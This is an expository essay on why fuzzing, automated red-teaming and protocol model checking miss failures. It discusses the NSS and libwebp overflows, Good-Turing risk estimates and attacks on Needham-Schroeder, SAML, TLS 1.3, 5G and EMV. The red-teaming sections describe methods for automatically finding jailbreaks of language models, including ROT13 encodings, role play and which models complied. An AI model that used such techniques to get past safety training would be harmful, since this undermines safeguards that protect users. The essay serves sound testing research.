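In 2021 Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero found a simple bug in Network Security Services (NSS), Mozilla's cryptography library. When NSS verified a digital signature, it copied the signature into a 2,048-byte buffer without checking that it would fit. A longer signature overwrote the data stored after the buffer, including pointers to functions that the program was about to call. Ormandy (2021) reproduced the resulting crash with three commands.

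Attackers could have exploited the flaw since 2012, and OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing NSS since at least 2014. Mozilla ran its own fuzzers too, along with nightly builds that used AddressSanitizer, which easily detects this kind of overflow. The oracle was therefore good enough. What went wrong was the way the fuzzers used the library:

- One fuzzer decoded its random input into objects such as keys, then discarded them. It might have built an oversized key, but it never used one to verify a signature.
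- Others did run the verification code, but always with the same fixed certificates, because they were testing the messages exchanged during a connection.

None of these harnesses combined a generated key with a signature check, so they could not trigger the failure, although the library could easily have received such an input from outside. OSS-Fuzz added up the coverage of all the NSS fuzzers, which made the vulnerable code look well tested even though the fuzzers that ran it could not generate a relevant input.

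Ormandy also criticises a 10,000-byte limit on fuzzed inputs, and recommends raising it to about 16.8 million bytes. The limit probably mattered less for this bug, because an RSA signature just long enough to overflow the buffer, plus the key it has to match, takes up only a little over 4,000 bytes. Ormandy found the bug with an experimental fuzzer that cuts certificates into records and recombines them, much as LangFuzz does with code, but he saw no reason why much cruder fuzzing couldn't have found it earlier.

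The 2023 flaw in libwebp, Google's library for WebP images, was much harder to reach. Attackers were already using it when Google released a fix. WebP's lossless format uses Huffman coding, which gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. To decode an image, the library builds five lookup tables from information in the file and writes them one after another into a block of memory. The programmers had calculated the maximum size of each valid table (654, 630, 630, 630 and 410 entries) and made the block just big enough for all five.

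The library wrote each table before it finished validating it. An attacker could therefore supply four valid tables of the maximum size and then a malformed fifth, which ran past the end of the block before the check rejected it. Isosceles worked this out from the published fix in *The WebP 0day*. If a single bit is wrong at any stage, the decoder reports an error without writing past the end of the block.

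This time the harnesses were adequate. SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities*, written by the lead developer of AFL++, reports that two of the library's seven existing fuzzing harnesses crashed when given a file prepared for the purpose, but the search had no realistic way to produce that file. The developer ran several differently configured copies of AFL++ on the vulnerable version, starting from five image files, and had no crash after three days. When he added a seed that already contained two thirds of the required tables, AFL++ still needed about 40 hours. The first version of the article said that AFL++ could find the flaw, but a partly corrupted file had been included among the seeds by mistake.

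Coverage guidance solved the four-letter header in the made-up image format because each correct letter took the program down a new path. In libwebp, a table that comes closer to the fatal size takes the same path as any other, so coverage can't guide the fuzzer toward that size. SRLabs estimates that the fuzzer would have to guess about 20 bytes without this guidance. If only one combination worked, the odds would be roughly one in 10⁴⁸. Isosceles found that many combinations work, but SRLabs still expects a random search to take longer than thousands of years. After the fix, Google released a new fuzzer aimed specifically at the Huffman code. Isosceles ran it for a while on the vulnerable version without finding the flaw.

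Both bugs are ordinary buffer overflows by the test of mechanism and defence, because a check on the size of each write would have stopped them. Programmers had known about this class for decades, yet years of clean results had not ruled it out.

### MAP-Elites: keeping the best find of each kind

A language model that writes attacks on another model can in principle write any text, so there are few attacks it cannot express. The main problem is getting the search to reach new kinds of attack. If the search rewards only success, the model tends to keep rewriting the attacks that already work.

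One way to counter this is to reward variety. Novelty search ignores the score while searching and favours whatever behaves differently from earlier finds. People still have to define what counts as different, and Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, note that the method copes badly with very large spaces of behaviours. Their own algorithm, MAP-Elites, combines variety with a score. In a search for robot designs, it works like this:

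1. A person chooses a score, such as speed, and some descriptors, such as height and weight. Dividing each descriptor into ranges gives a grid, with one cell for tall, light robots, another for tall, heavy ones, and so on.
2. The program generates some random designs, measures them and puts each in the matching cell. If two designs belong in the same cell, it keeps the faster one.
3. It picks a stored design at random, makes an altered copy and measures the copy.
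4. It puts the copy in the cell that matches the copy's own height and weight. If that cell already holds a faster design, it discards the copy instead.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

The search produces a map of the fastest robot found for each combination of height and weight. A slow design can still be useful, because altering it may produce the fastest design for a different combination.

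Mouret and Clune write that a cell may stay empty because no design has that combination of features or because the search failed to find one. An empty cell alone therefore can't show that the combination is impossible.

Even a full map guarantees only that its designs differ in the descriptors someone chose. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that the best designs in different cells are likely to have much in common and to come from a small part of the search space. An engineer can use that similarity to find good designs faster, but in a search for failures it means that a full map could contain many versions of the same failure.

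### Rainbow Teaming's grid of attacks

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to attacks on language models. Its main grid has ten risk categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. In each round, the program takes a prompt from the grid and chooses a different cell to aim for, favouring cells where the current attack is weak. A language model rewrites the prompt for the new risk category and then for the new style. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original. Otherwise the target model answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares that answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The program keeps the prompt that drew the more unsafe answer.

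After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 rated about 92 percent of the prompts in the grid as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98 percent against two less robust models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Prompts found against one model worked on another about half the time on average, but the rate ranged from 1 to 93 percent depending on the pair of models.

The team then trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse prompts from 12 such grids. The success rate of prompts from three held-out grids fell from 92 to 0.3 percent. But when the team ran Rainbow Teaming again on the retrained model, the search found new prompts within the same 100 cells that succeeded 39 percent of the time. The 0.3 percent therefore measures resistance to attacks found against the old model. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, reports that the method also helped evaluate and improve the safety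 of Meta's Llama 3 models.

The grid makes the search cover many combinations of risk and style, but it doesn't make the prompts differ in any other way. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity check, the success rate rose to 99 percent because the search reused its best prompts in many cells. A score for shared wording among the prompts also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79. The check compares only the wording of a prompt with that of its parent, so two prompts that use the same trick in different words can both pass.

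The labels may also be wrong, because the program chooses the cell for a new prompt before the prompt is written, and no classifier checks that the prompt fits. A cell for misspellings therefore holds whatever the rewriting model produced when told to use misspellings, even if the result contains none.

Keeping only one prompt per cell is a bigger problem for finding new failure classes. If a prompt revealed a new mechanism but produced a slightly less unsafe answer than the one already recorded, the program would discard it. Adding descriptors soon becomes impractical. Ten options each for language, number of turns, file format and tone would expand the grid from 100 cells to a million, and 2,000 rounds could fill at most 2,000 of them.

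The researchers also made most of the important choices here by listing the categories beforehand and writing example prompts by hand for each attack style. The search was good at finding wordings that worked within those styles, and most of these were instances or variants of known jailbreaks.

### Loosening the grid

Two papers from 2026 changed what the search varies or how it sorts what it finds. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, June 2026) describes a search over attack strategies instead of wordings. Each attack is a short record that contains a main strategy, an optional second one, a persona and an encoding that disguises the text, such as ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. A program uses templates to turn the record into a prompt. The search sorts attacks into 216 cells, one for each combination of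 six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length.

The search ran for up to 30 generations of 30 attacks on each of four models and filled 36 cells. Attacks that combined ROT13 with a hypothetical scenario worked on GPT-4o-mini, and direct requests in ROT13 worked on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never complied, while Devstral-small-2, a coding model without dedicated safety training, complied under every strategy. These results are weak evidence about actual harm because every prompt used the same vague request for help with "something harmful", and the oracle only checked for refusal phrases, with an estimated error rate of 12 percent.

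The number of filled cells stopped growing after about 20 generations, which Mitra takes as a sign that the budget was sufficient. Growth may instead have stopped because many of the 180 empty cells are impossible to fill, since the templates and the fixed request largely determine prompt length. All six strategies were jailbreak types from earlier papers. The search could pair them in new ways but could not produce a strategy outside the list. In this respect it is more restricted than Rainbow Teaming, whose rewriting model can depart from its instructions.

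In November, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) replaced preset cells with "species", which are groups of prompts with similar text. The search uses these species to decide which prompts to alter or combine next. It started from 50 harmful prompts from published datasets. The same version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the new prompts and answered them, and an OpenAI moderation tool scored the answers for illicit content.

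The researchers tried two measures of similarity. One compares numerical representations of the texts' meaning, and the other uses a model to estimate whether each text implies the other. They also tried two ways of forming species. The leader method adds a prompt to a species if it is close to that species' best member. The density method links close neighbours into chains, so two quite different prompts can join the same species if other prompts link them. The researchers ran each setup ten times, with 2,000 prompts per run.

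| Similarity measure | How species form | Median number of species | Median score of the top 50 prompts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Meaning | Density | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | Density | 2 | 0.80 |
| None | No species | n/a | 0.60 |

The density method had higher median scores than the leader method, but with only ten runs per setup, the difference could be chance. Having more species did not reliably make the best prompts more varied, and the diversity of the top 50 fell during the search in every setup.

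The setups did differ in how varied their best finds were. With the density method and the meaning measure, the 21 species in the highest score band covered 20 topics. With the implication measure instead, 70 prompts in that band belonged to no species, and 34 of them came from a single starting prompt about SQL injection, a common attack on databases.

Shelar and Desell labelled these high-scoring prompts by the topics of the starting prompts. These labels record what a prompt asks for, such as help with phishing, but not how it gets past the model's refusals. The search could have produced an unfamiliar style of attack, but its label would still have been one of the old topics. The paper doesn't report any new style.

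## Statistical estimates of what a search has left undiscovered

A fuzzer that has run for a week without finding a failure might still find one in the next minute. The run provides some evidence of how likely that is. The fuzzer probably has more to find if it keeps triggering new behaviour, and little left to find if nearly all the behaviour it triggers is repeated.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts statistical methods from ecology to estimate what a search has left undiscovered. An ecologist who traps insects in a rainforest never catches every species, but can estimate from the catch how much is missing. In software testing, each input corresponds to a trapped insect and each distinct program behaviour to a species. The tester decides what counts as distinct, for example a path through the code or a crash at a particular place. Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare species in the catch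 hold almost all the available information about the species still missing.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose a fuzzer has run *n* inputs, drawing each one independently from the same distribution, and each input showed exactly one species. An input showed something that the others didn't only if its species appears exactly once in the sample. Such a species is called a singleton, and *f*₁ is the number of singletons.

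So *f*₁ of the *n* inputs would each have counted as a discovery if it had come last. Each input was equally likely to come last, because the fuzzer chose them all in the same way. The chance that the last input is a discovery is therefore about *f*₁/*n*, and for a large sample the chance for the next input is almost the same.

If species *i* turns up with probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of singletons after *n* inputs is the sum of *n pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹ over all species. Dividing by *n* gives the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that input number *n* shows a species that none of the earlier ones showed. The tester can therefore estimate this chance by dividing the observed number of singletons by *n*, without knowing the probabilities or the number of species. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this estimate during their wartime work on the Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing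 Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts.

If a million runs produce 12 singletons (species seen exactly once), the estimated probability that the next run finds a new species is 12/1,000,000, or 0.000012. The tester can expect to need roughly 83,000 more runs to find one. With only 12 singletons, the estimate could easily be off by a third by chance.

If none of the million runs failed, the same number gives an upper bound on the risk of failure, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes. Any failure the oracle can detect would be a new species, so the chance that the next input exposes one is at most about 0.000012, or one in 83,000. This bound covers only one input, and at a thousand runs a second, 83,000 runs take less than a minute and a half. A tester who wants a meaningful assurance therefore has to decide how many future runs it should cover.

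### How many species remain

Böhme tried the method on libjpeg-turbo, an image library, using AFL and AddressSanitizer. Each combination of a path through the code and whether the run crashed counted as a species. AFL already displayed the time since it last found a new path. After 12 hours of fuzzing, that time was about 18 minutes, and after 24 hours it was 31 seconds. By that measure, the search seemed to be going better at 24 hours than at 12.

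The singletons led to the opposite conclusion. After 12 hours, 447 singletons in 63.6 million inputs implied a new path about every minute and a half. After 24 hours, 95 in 124.8 million implied a new path about every 15 minutes. AFL had still found no crashes after a week.

Ecologists also estimate the total number of species. A common formula, due to Anne Chao, estimates the number still unseen as *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. After 24 hours *f*₂ was 42, so the formula gives about 107 unseen paths and a total of roughly 5,200. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths, more than the estimated total.

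Chao offered the formula only as a lower bound, because some probability of seeing a new species always remains, and any number of species can share it. A 0.000012 chance of seeing a new behaviour could come from one undiscovered behaviour, or from a million with a chance of about one in 83 billion each. A low Good-Turing estimate therefore doesn't mean that few kinds of failure remain.

Larger experiments have confirmed that the total is hard to estimate. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) examined week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, totalling more than a century of processor time. When they plotted coverage against the logarithm of time, they could find a ceiling for only one program. On programs with an unknown ceiling, every statistical estimator they tested predicted maximums that the fuzzers later exceeded.

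Fitting the data more closely doesn't seem to improve the estimates. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, fitted six probability distributions to coverage data from seven programs. The best-fitting distribution estimated total reachable coverage no more accurately than methods that assume no particular distribution. Attanayake and colleagues also report that the older methods often overestimate the total, whereas Liyanage and colleagues had earlier found mostly underestimates.

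### Guided fuzzers change their own odds

The Good-Turing derivation assumes that the odds stay fixed, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes them by design, because whenever it saves a promising input, it starts mutating that input too. In the made-up image format with the four-letter header, a fuzzer that changes one byte at a time has no chance of triggering the array overrun on its next try if it is working from a file with three correct letters and a length of zero. Once it has saved a file with all four letters, the chance rises to about one in eight, an increase that no count of singletons from the earlier runs could have predicted.

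Researchers call the problem adaptive bias. Böhme's 2018 experiments, in which AFL fuzzed six programs for a total of 8.2 months, suggested that the estimates worked reasonably well despite it. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the estimates substantially understate the risk in guided fuzzing. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need a run orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk.

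They proposed two corrections. The Reset estimator counts singletons only among runs made since a recent addition to the corpus. The Mean Local estimator keeps a separate count for each saved input, estimates the chance that mutating that input will reveal something new, and averages these chances, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each input.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, addressed the opposite error, an overestimate that occurs even when the odds are fixed. If the species are blocks of code, one input can discover hundreds of them at once, because reaching one block often means running many others. In their illustration, the hundredth run enters a rarely visited part of a program and raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. The usual formula then gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that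 contain at least one singleton. Three of the hundred runs do, so their estimate is 0.03.

They tested this on eight programs using AFL++ with coverage guidance switched off. In one 24-hour campaign on the font library FreeType, the 425 singletons came from only 59 inputs. When the fuzzer then ran as many inputs again as in the whole campaign, 58 of the new inputs reached new code. Across the eight programs, the new method's median error was about a fifth of the old one's.

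Guided fuzzing is still much harder to assess. With guidance on, the Reset estimates were too low by a factor of about 2,600 on a geometric average, and the Mean Local estimates were about 70 times too high. Counting runs instead of singletons reduced the Mean Local error to about 33 times, ranging from roughly twice the true value for the database SQLite to nearly 700 times for JsonCpp, a library for reading data files. One reason for the overestimates is that the method gives a high default chance to saved inputs that the fuzzer hasn't mutated yet. Overestimates waste computing time, but they are safer than underestimates, which can lead an engineer to stop too early.

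These errors are in estimates of the chance of reaching new code, and most new code contains no bug. In four programs with bugs that unguided fuzzing could find, even the improved estimate was dozens to hundreds of times higher than the chance of finding a new bug.

Another proposal is to wait until guidance no longer makes much difference. The suggested sign is that the number of species seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, published a plan to test this by comparing guided and unguided fuzzers at that point. They also plan to use synthetic programs with a known amount of reachable code, as *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) had proposed.

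### The cost of the next bug

A tester who isn't satisfied with the estimate can buy more machines. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) used more than four years of processor time to study the effect of adding machines.

| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Runs per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
| 25 from a Google test suite, each with a known vulnerability | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
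| 6 other open-source programs | AFL | At least 96 hours (90 days for one) | 10 |

They concluded that finding the same bugs faster takes proportionally more machines, so twice as many machines need half the time, but that finding more bugs in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines for each additional bug. In their example, each new bug found within 24 hours might require doubling the number of machines again.

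Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by rescaling time. A bug that took 64 minutes to find on one machine counted as taking one minute on 64 machines. The method therefore assumes a proportional speed-up, which is why 512 simulated machines needed less than a minute to cause the 166 crashes that took one machine almost six hours.

The exponential growth in search effort is an empirical finding. When Böhme and Falk plotted additional vulnerabilities in the Google test suite against the number of doublings, a straight line explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. Additional crashes in the OSS-Fuzz programs followed a similar line. The AFL results were less regular, and for three of the six programs, repeated doubling didn't steadily increase the number of inputs worth saving.

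Böhme and Falk's explanation is that a few behaviours are very common and a great many are very rare. Suppose one bug turns up once in a million runs, the next once in two million, the next once in four million, and so on. A search of a million runs will probably find the first bug, and roughly one more each time the number of runs doubles. Finding ten more bugs therefore takes about a thousand times as many runs. This pattern would not hold if all the bugs were equally likely.

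Parallel fuzzing takes more computation in practice than in the simulation, because the simulated machines can all use a newly saved input immediately. In a preliminary experiment, 32 guided fuzzers that didn't share the inputs they saved did little better than 32 unguided ones.

The result also assumes that the fuzzer stays the same. Practitioners who discussed the paper with Böhme and Falk objected that a bug's difficulty isn't fixed, since better mutations or feedback can reduce the fuzzing needed to find it by orders of magnitude. AFL++ found the libwebp flaw with the help of a partly prepared seed, which shows that changing the search can achieve much more than adding computing time, although the seed came from someone who already knew the bug. Böhme and Falk counted vulnerabilities and crashes without sorting them by mechanism, so their data can't show how much fuzzing it takes to find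 a new failure class.

### Behaviours the estimate leaves out

Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only over the inputs AFL can generate from its seeds and mutations. An input outside that space has probability zero and adds nothing to the estimate. The calculator grammar that always pairs its brackets can't produce `(1+2`, so its fuzzer could run until the Good-Turing estimate was close to zero without testing for that bug. The harnesses that tested Mozilla's signature check with fixed certificates had the same limitation, so their clean runs could have produced a very low estimate while the overflow remained exploitable.

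The estimate also leaves out failures that the observer can't distinguish from normal behaviour. Suppose a text-search library returns a wrong match after following the same path as a correct one. A fuzzer that defines species by path and crash will count both runs as the same species. Wrong matches could occur in one run out of a hundred while the estimate was 0.000012, because the upper bound applies only to failures that the oracle detects.

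Even an accurate estimate may be a poor measure of security, because attackers don't pick their inputs at random. A very low estimate for the libwebp overflow would have been correct, since random mutation had almost no chance of producing a file that triggered it, but attackers had built such a file.

A tester could apply the same method to failure classes by treating each class as a species. Suppose a search finds 500 failures, and engineers sort them by cause into 20 classes, three of which contain a single failure. If the search draws failures independently and with fixed odds, the chance that the next one belongs to a new class is about 3/500, or 0.6 percent. Before the tester can count the classes, someone has to work out the mechanism behind each failure. If the engineers mistakenly put a failure with a new mechanism into an existing class, the tester will count too few single-failure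 classes and the estimate will be too low.

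## Model checking of published security protocols

A model checker examines every behaviour of a simplified description of a system, so if it finishes without finding a violation, the description contains none. A fuzzer only samples a program's behaviour, so its users have to estimate what the samples missed. Security protocols suit model checking because their core is often only three or four messages long.

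Before the search starts, someone has to write a model of the protocol, decide what the attacker can do and state a security property. The model specifies what each honest participant sends, which replies it accepts and when it treats the exchange as complete. The property might be, for example, that Bob never completes a session with Alice unless Alice started one with Bob.

Protocol models usually use the attacker defined by the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. *MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dolev-Yao attacker as controlling the network and able to intercept, replay, drop and compose messages. The attacker can encrypt or decrypt a message with the right key, but it can't break encryption, so without the key it can only store the encrypted message and send it on.

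From the starting state, the checker tries every message that an honest participant could send next and every message that the attacker could build from what it has seen, then repeats this from each resulting state. A sequence of these steps is a trace, and a trace that violates the property is an attack. The model and the attacker together generate the cases to check, as a fuzzer's generator does, and the property serves as the oracle.

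FDR, the tool used in the best-known early case, explores a small, fixed number of sessions. ProVerif and Tamarin use symbolic reasoning and can cover any number of sessions. ProVerif turns the protocol and the attacker into if-then statements, such as "if the attacker knows this message, it can obtain that one", and combines them. Tamarin describes a protocol as rules that replace one collection of facts with another. *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* (2017) shows that no algorithm can decide every case once the number of sessions is unlimited, so these tools sometimes run forever. Verifying a large protocol can take months, according to *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026).

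### Lowe's attack, message by message

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two computers confirm each other's identity. Each participant has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message to it, and a secret key that decrypts those messages. The protocol also uses nonces, random numbers that a participant generates for a single session. Without the steps that fetch public keys, it has three messages:

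1. Alice sends Bob a nonce, Na, and her name, encrypted with Bob's key.
2. Bob sends Alice Na and a nonce of his own, Nb, encrypted with Alice's key.
3. Alice sends Nb back to Bob, encrypted with Bob's key.

Paulson (2022) explains in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that Bob proves to Alice that he is present by returning the nonce Na, and Alice proves her presence to Bob with the third message. Only the owner of the right secret key could have read each nonce.

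*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed how an intruder, here called Mallory, can impersonate Alice. Mallory is an ordinary network user with his own key, and the attack begins when Alice contacts him.

1. Alice starts a normal session with Mallory by sending him Na and her name, encrypted with Mallory's key.
2. Mallory decrypts this, encrypts the same contents with Bob's key and sends them to Bob, pretending to be Alice.
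3. Bob replies to "Alice" with Na and Nb, encrypted with Alice's key. Mallory intercepts the reply but can't read it.
4. Mallory forwards the reply to Alice unchanged. It contains Na, so it looks like the answer she expects from him.
5. Alice decrypts it and returns Nb to Mallory, encrypted with Mallory's key.
6. Mallory decrypts Nb, encrypts it with Bob's key and sends it to Bob.

Bob now believes he has completed a session with Alice. Lowe points out that if Bob is a bank, Mallory can use the two nonces to authenticate an order to move £1,000 from Alice's account to his own. Mallory did not need to break the encryption, because Alice decrypted Bob's nonce for him.

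Lowe's remedy was to add Bob's name to the second message. Alice is expecting Mallory's name there, so she rejects the forwarded reply.

### What BAN logic had assured

The protocol had been in print for 17 years by then, and it had a published proof. In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham himself analyzed it with a logic of belief, now known as BAN logic after their initials, that works out what each participant is entitled to believe after each message. They found one weakness, that participants couldn't tell whether the public keys they received were current. They concluded that if the keys were current, Alice and Bob would end up with secrets that each could believe only the two of them shared.

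BAN logic allowed for hostile outsiders but did not try to deal with dishonest participants. Mallory has a valid key, and Alice willingly gives him Na because she wants to talk to him. When he passes it to Bob, Bob assumes that only he and Alice know it. Lowe calls the BAN proof incorrect. It could also be read as a correct proof for a network where every user is honest, but most users would want a much stronger assurance.

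### What FDR did and what Lowe did

Lowe's 1995 paper doesn't mention a tool. His 1996 paper, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, says that he used FDR to discover the attack and that he had already reported it. The two papers don't settle whether Lowe or the tool found it first.

For the model-checking experiment, Lowe modelled one initiator, Alice, and one responder, Bob, each with one nonce. He gave the intruder an identity and a key so that other participants could start sessions with it, and he wrote a separate property for each side's assurance. The model checker, FDR, confirmed that Alice could trust she was talking to Bob. It then found that Bob had no such assurance about Alice, and produced a trace of eight events leading to the failure. Lowe translated the trace into an attack of six messages. He reports that tests of this kind typically took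 less than two minutes.

In this discovery, Lowe chose the property, set the search space and recognised the result, and FDR found the attack trace. The trace combines two sessions in a way that is easy to overlook by hand, but FDR could find it only because Lowe had allowed the attacker to be a legitimate user.

FDR found no attack on the corrected protocol in the same small system. Lowe then proved by hand that a larger system would be no weaker. To impersonate Bob to Alice, Mallory has to answer a nonce that Alice encrypted for Bob. He can't read it, so he can only replay the encrypted part to Bob in a second session and use Bob's reply. That attack needs only Alice, Bob and two sessions, so FDR would already have found it in the small system. Lowe made a similar argument for impersonating Alice, and showed that several cooperating intruders can achieve no more than one.

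The proof assumes that Mallory can't cut an encrypted message into smaller encrypted messages. Lowe notes that cipher block chaining, a common way of encrypting long messages, can allow this, so his proof doesn't apply there.

Lowe also points out that his correction follows Abadi and Needham's 1994 rule that a message should name a participant explicitly if the participant's identity matters to its meaning. A designer who followed that rule would have prevented the attack without knowing about it. The attack does get past the nonces, the protocol's defence against impersonation by replay, so it is a variant of a known class in which a message fails to show whom it is for.

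### Credentials that reach the wrong party

In 2008 Alessandro Armando and colleagues found the same omission in a service that companies were using to log their staff in to Google's applications. It was based on SAML, a standard for single sign-on, in which a user logs in once with an identity provider. The provider then signs a statement about the user, and the user's browser passes it to whichever service the user wants to use. Google's version left that service's name out of the statement, so a dishonest service that received the statement could use it to log in to Google as that user.

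Researchers modelled both the SAML single sign-on standard and Google's version of it, which left out some of the standard's fields, evidently because Google considered them unnecessary. The model checker SATMC found an attack on Google's version. The researchers reproduced the attack on a real deployment, and Google changed its service. The attack belongs to the same class as Lowe's attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol, since Lowe's remedy of naming the intended recipient also stops it.

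The designers of TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web connections, asked for formal analysis before they finished the standard. In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues used Tamarin to prove the main security properties of draft 10. When they added a feature the working group was planning, which would let a client identify itself after a connection had begun, Tamarin found that a malicious server could impersonate one of its own clients to another server. The attack sets up two connections that look alike, resumes both, and relays the client's signature from one to the other. The next draft changed what the client signs, so the flaw never reached the finished standard.

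The new attack is a variant of the triple handshake attack, a similar relay that researchers carried out against the previous version of TLS in 2014. The designers of TLS 1.3 had built in a defence against that attack, but the new one got around it by combining resumption with late identification. Tamarin did more than confirm a suspicion, because each feature seemed safe on its own and the attack required using both in a particular sequence.

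The 5G key agreement protocol also failed to tie credentials to the right party. When a phone connects through a 5G operator, the user's home network tells that operator who the user is and which key to use. David Basin and colleagues analysed the protocol with Tamarin in 2018 and found that the standard didn't state clearly enough that both must belong to the same session. If two phones connected at once, the operator could attach one user's identity to the other's key, and might bill the wrong customer. Cremers and Martin Dehnel-Wild found the same kind of confusion in a separate Tamarin analysis and worked with 3GPP, which writes the standard, to get it corrected.

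The 5G analysis also found a way to track phones, which people had expected the new standard to make harder by encrypting each subscriber's permanent identity. An attacker records a login challenge and replays it to nearby phones. The phone that originally received the challenge replies with a different error from the others, which reveals that its owner is present. This is an instance of an attack that Myrto Arapinis and colleagues described against 3G phones in 2012.

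### A claim to a new class

Audience injection is the strongest recent candidate for a new failure class found by formal protocol analysis. It concerns a login standard in which a client program identifies itself to a server with a signed statement, whose "audience" field names the server it is for. In some versions of the standard, the client fills in this field using information from the server it is contacting. A malicious server can supply a value that refers to an honest server, collect the client's signed statement and use it to impersonate the client to the honest server.

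Pedram Hosseyni, Ralf Küsters and Tim Würtele of the University of Stuttgart found the audience injection attack while analysing the OpenID Federation protocol. It also affected OpenID Connect, which people use to log in with Google or Apple accounts, and FAPI 2.0, which protects bank and health records. The university's press release, *Audience Injection* (Gehrke, 2026), describes it as an entirely new class of attack and dates the discovery to summer 2025. But *Updates to Audience Values for ASs* (Jones, 2025) records that the researchers disclosed it to the relevant standards group in January 2025, and *OSW 2026 Progress Report on Handling an Actionable Security Vulnerability* (Jones, 2026) dates the analysis to mid-2024.

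The Stuttgart remedy limits the client to one audience value per server, so a malicious server can no longer choose it. Some affected organisations have already updated their systems, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Notice of a Security Vulnerability*. The IETF's *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (2026), a draft from the body that maintains many internet standards, lists the attack as new.

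Audience injection is certainly new in form, because it defeats the field that should prevent relays. But a defence that reliably ties a signed statement to the server receiving it would stop both audience injection and the 2008 attack on Google, so by that test audience injection is a variant of the 2008 attack. Hosseyni and his colleagues could reasonably reply that letting an attacker choose the recipient's name is a different mechanism from omitting it.

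Audience injection was also not discovered automatically. The Stuttgart researchers work with a very detailed mathematical model of the web, and Gehrke describes computer assistance with the proofs as a future goal. Fett, Küsters and Schmitz had earlier used the same institute's approach in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (2016), finding previously unknown attacks on the widely used authorisation standard while trying to prove it secure.

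### Card payments without the PIN

Terminals ask for a PIN for contactless purchases above a set limit so that a stolen card is much less useful. The EMV standard behind these payments is more than 2,000 pages long. Basin, Ralf Sasse and Jorge Toro-Pozo modelled it in Tamarin and published two attacks in 2021.

One attack applied to Visa cards. The card sends the terminal a field that can indicate that the customer has already confirmed their identity on their own device, as happens when someone pays by phone. This field had no cryptographic protection, so an attacker with a stolen card could place two phones between the card and the terminal, change the field in transit and pay without a PIN. The other attack made a terminal treat a Mastercard as a Visa card, because the choice of card brand was also unprotected, and then used the first attack. The researchers carried out both attacks with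 real cards. Mastercard later introduced a defence, which the researchers confirmed blocked the second attack.

Steven Murdoch and colleagues showed in 2010 that a device between a stolen card and a terminal could falsely report that the customer had entered the right PIN. The 2021 attacks are variants of this one. They also change an unprotected message about how the customer confirmed their identity, but they use different fields and work on contactless payments. Protecting every message the terminal relies on would stop all of these attacks.

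### Models written by language models

Most of the human work in these cases went into writing the protocol model. A language model could do much of this, but its mistakes may be hard to detect. *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (2026) warns that a protocol model can pass verification while describing the wrong protocol. For example, if the participants in a faulty model can never complete the exchange, nobody ever sends the secret, and Tamarin correctly proves that the attacker never learns it.

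Xiao and colleagues' system, MASTA, divides the work of modelling a protocol in Tamarin between three language-model agents: one writes the rules, one writes the properties, and one uses Tamarin's results to decide what to fix. After each new rule, Tamarin checks that an honest run is still possible. The researchers tested MASTA on 10 protocols and 139 altered versions, and it scored higher on average than the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. The test measures modelling skill rather than discovery, because people had prepared the reference answers. The researchers also gave the agents a template for the properties.

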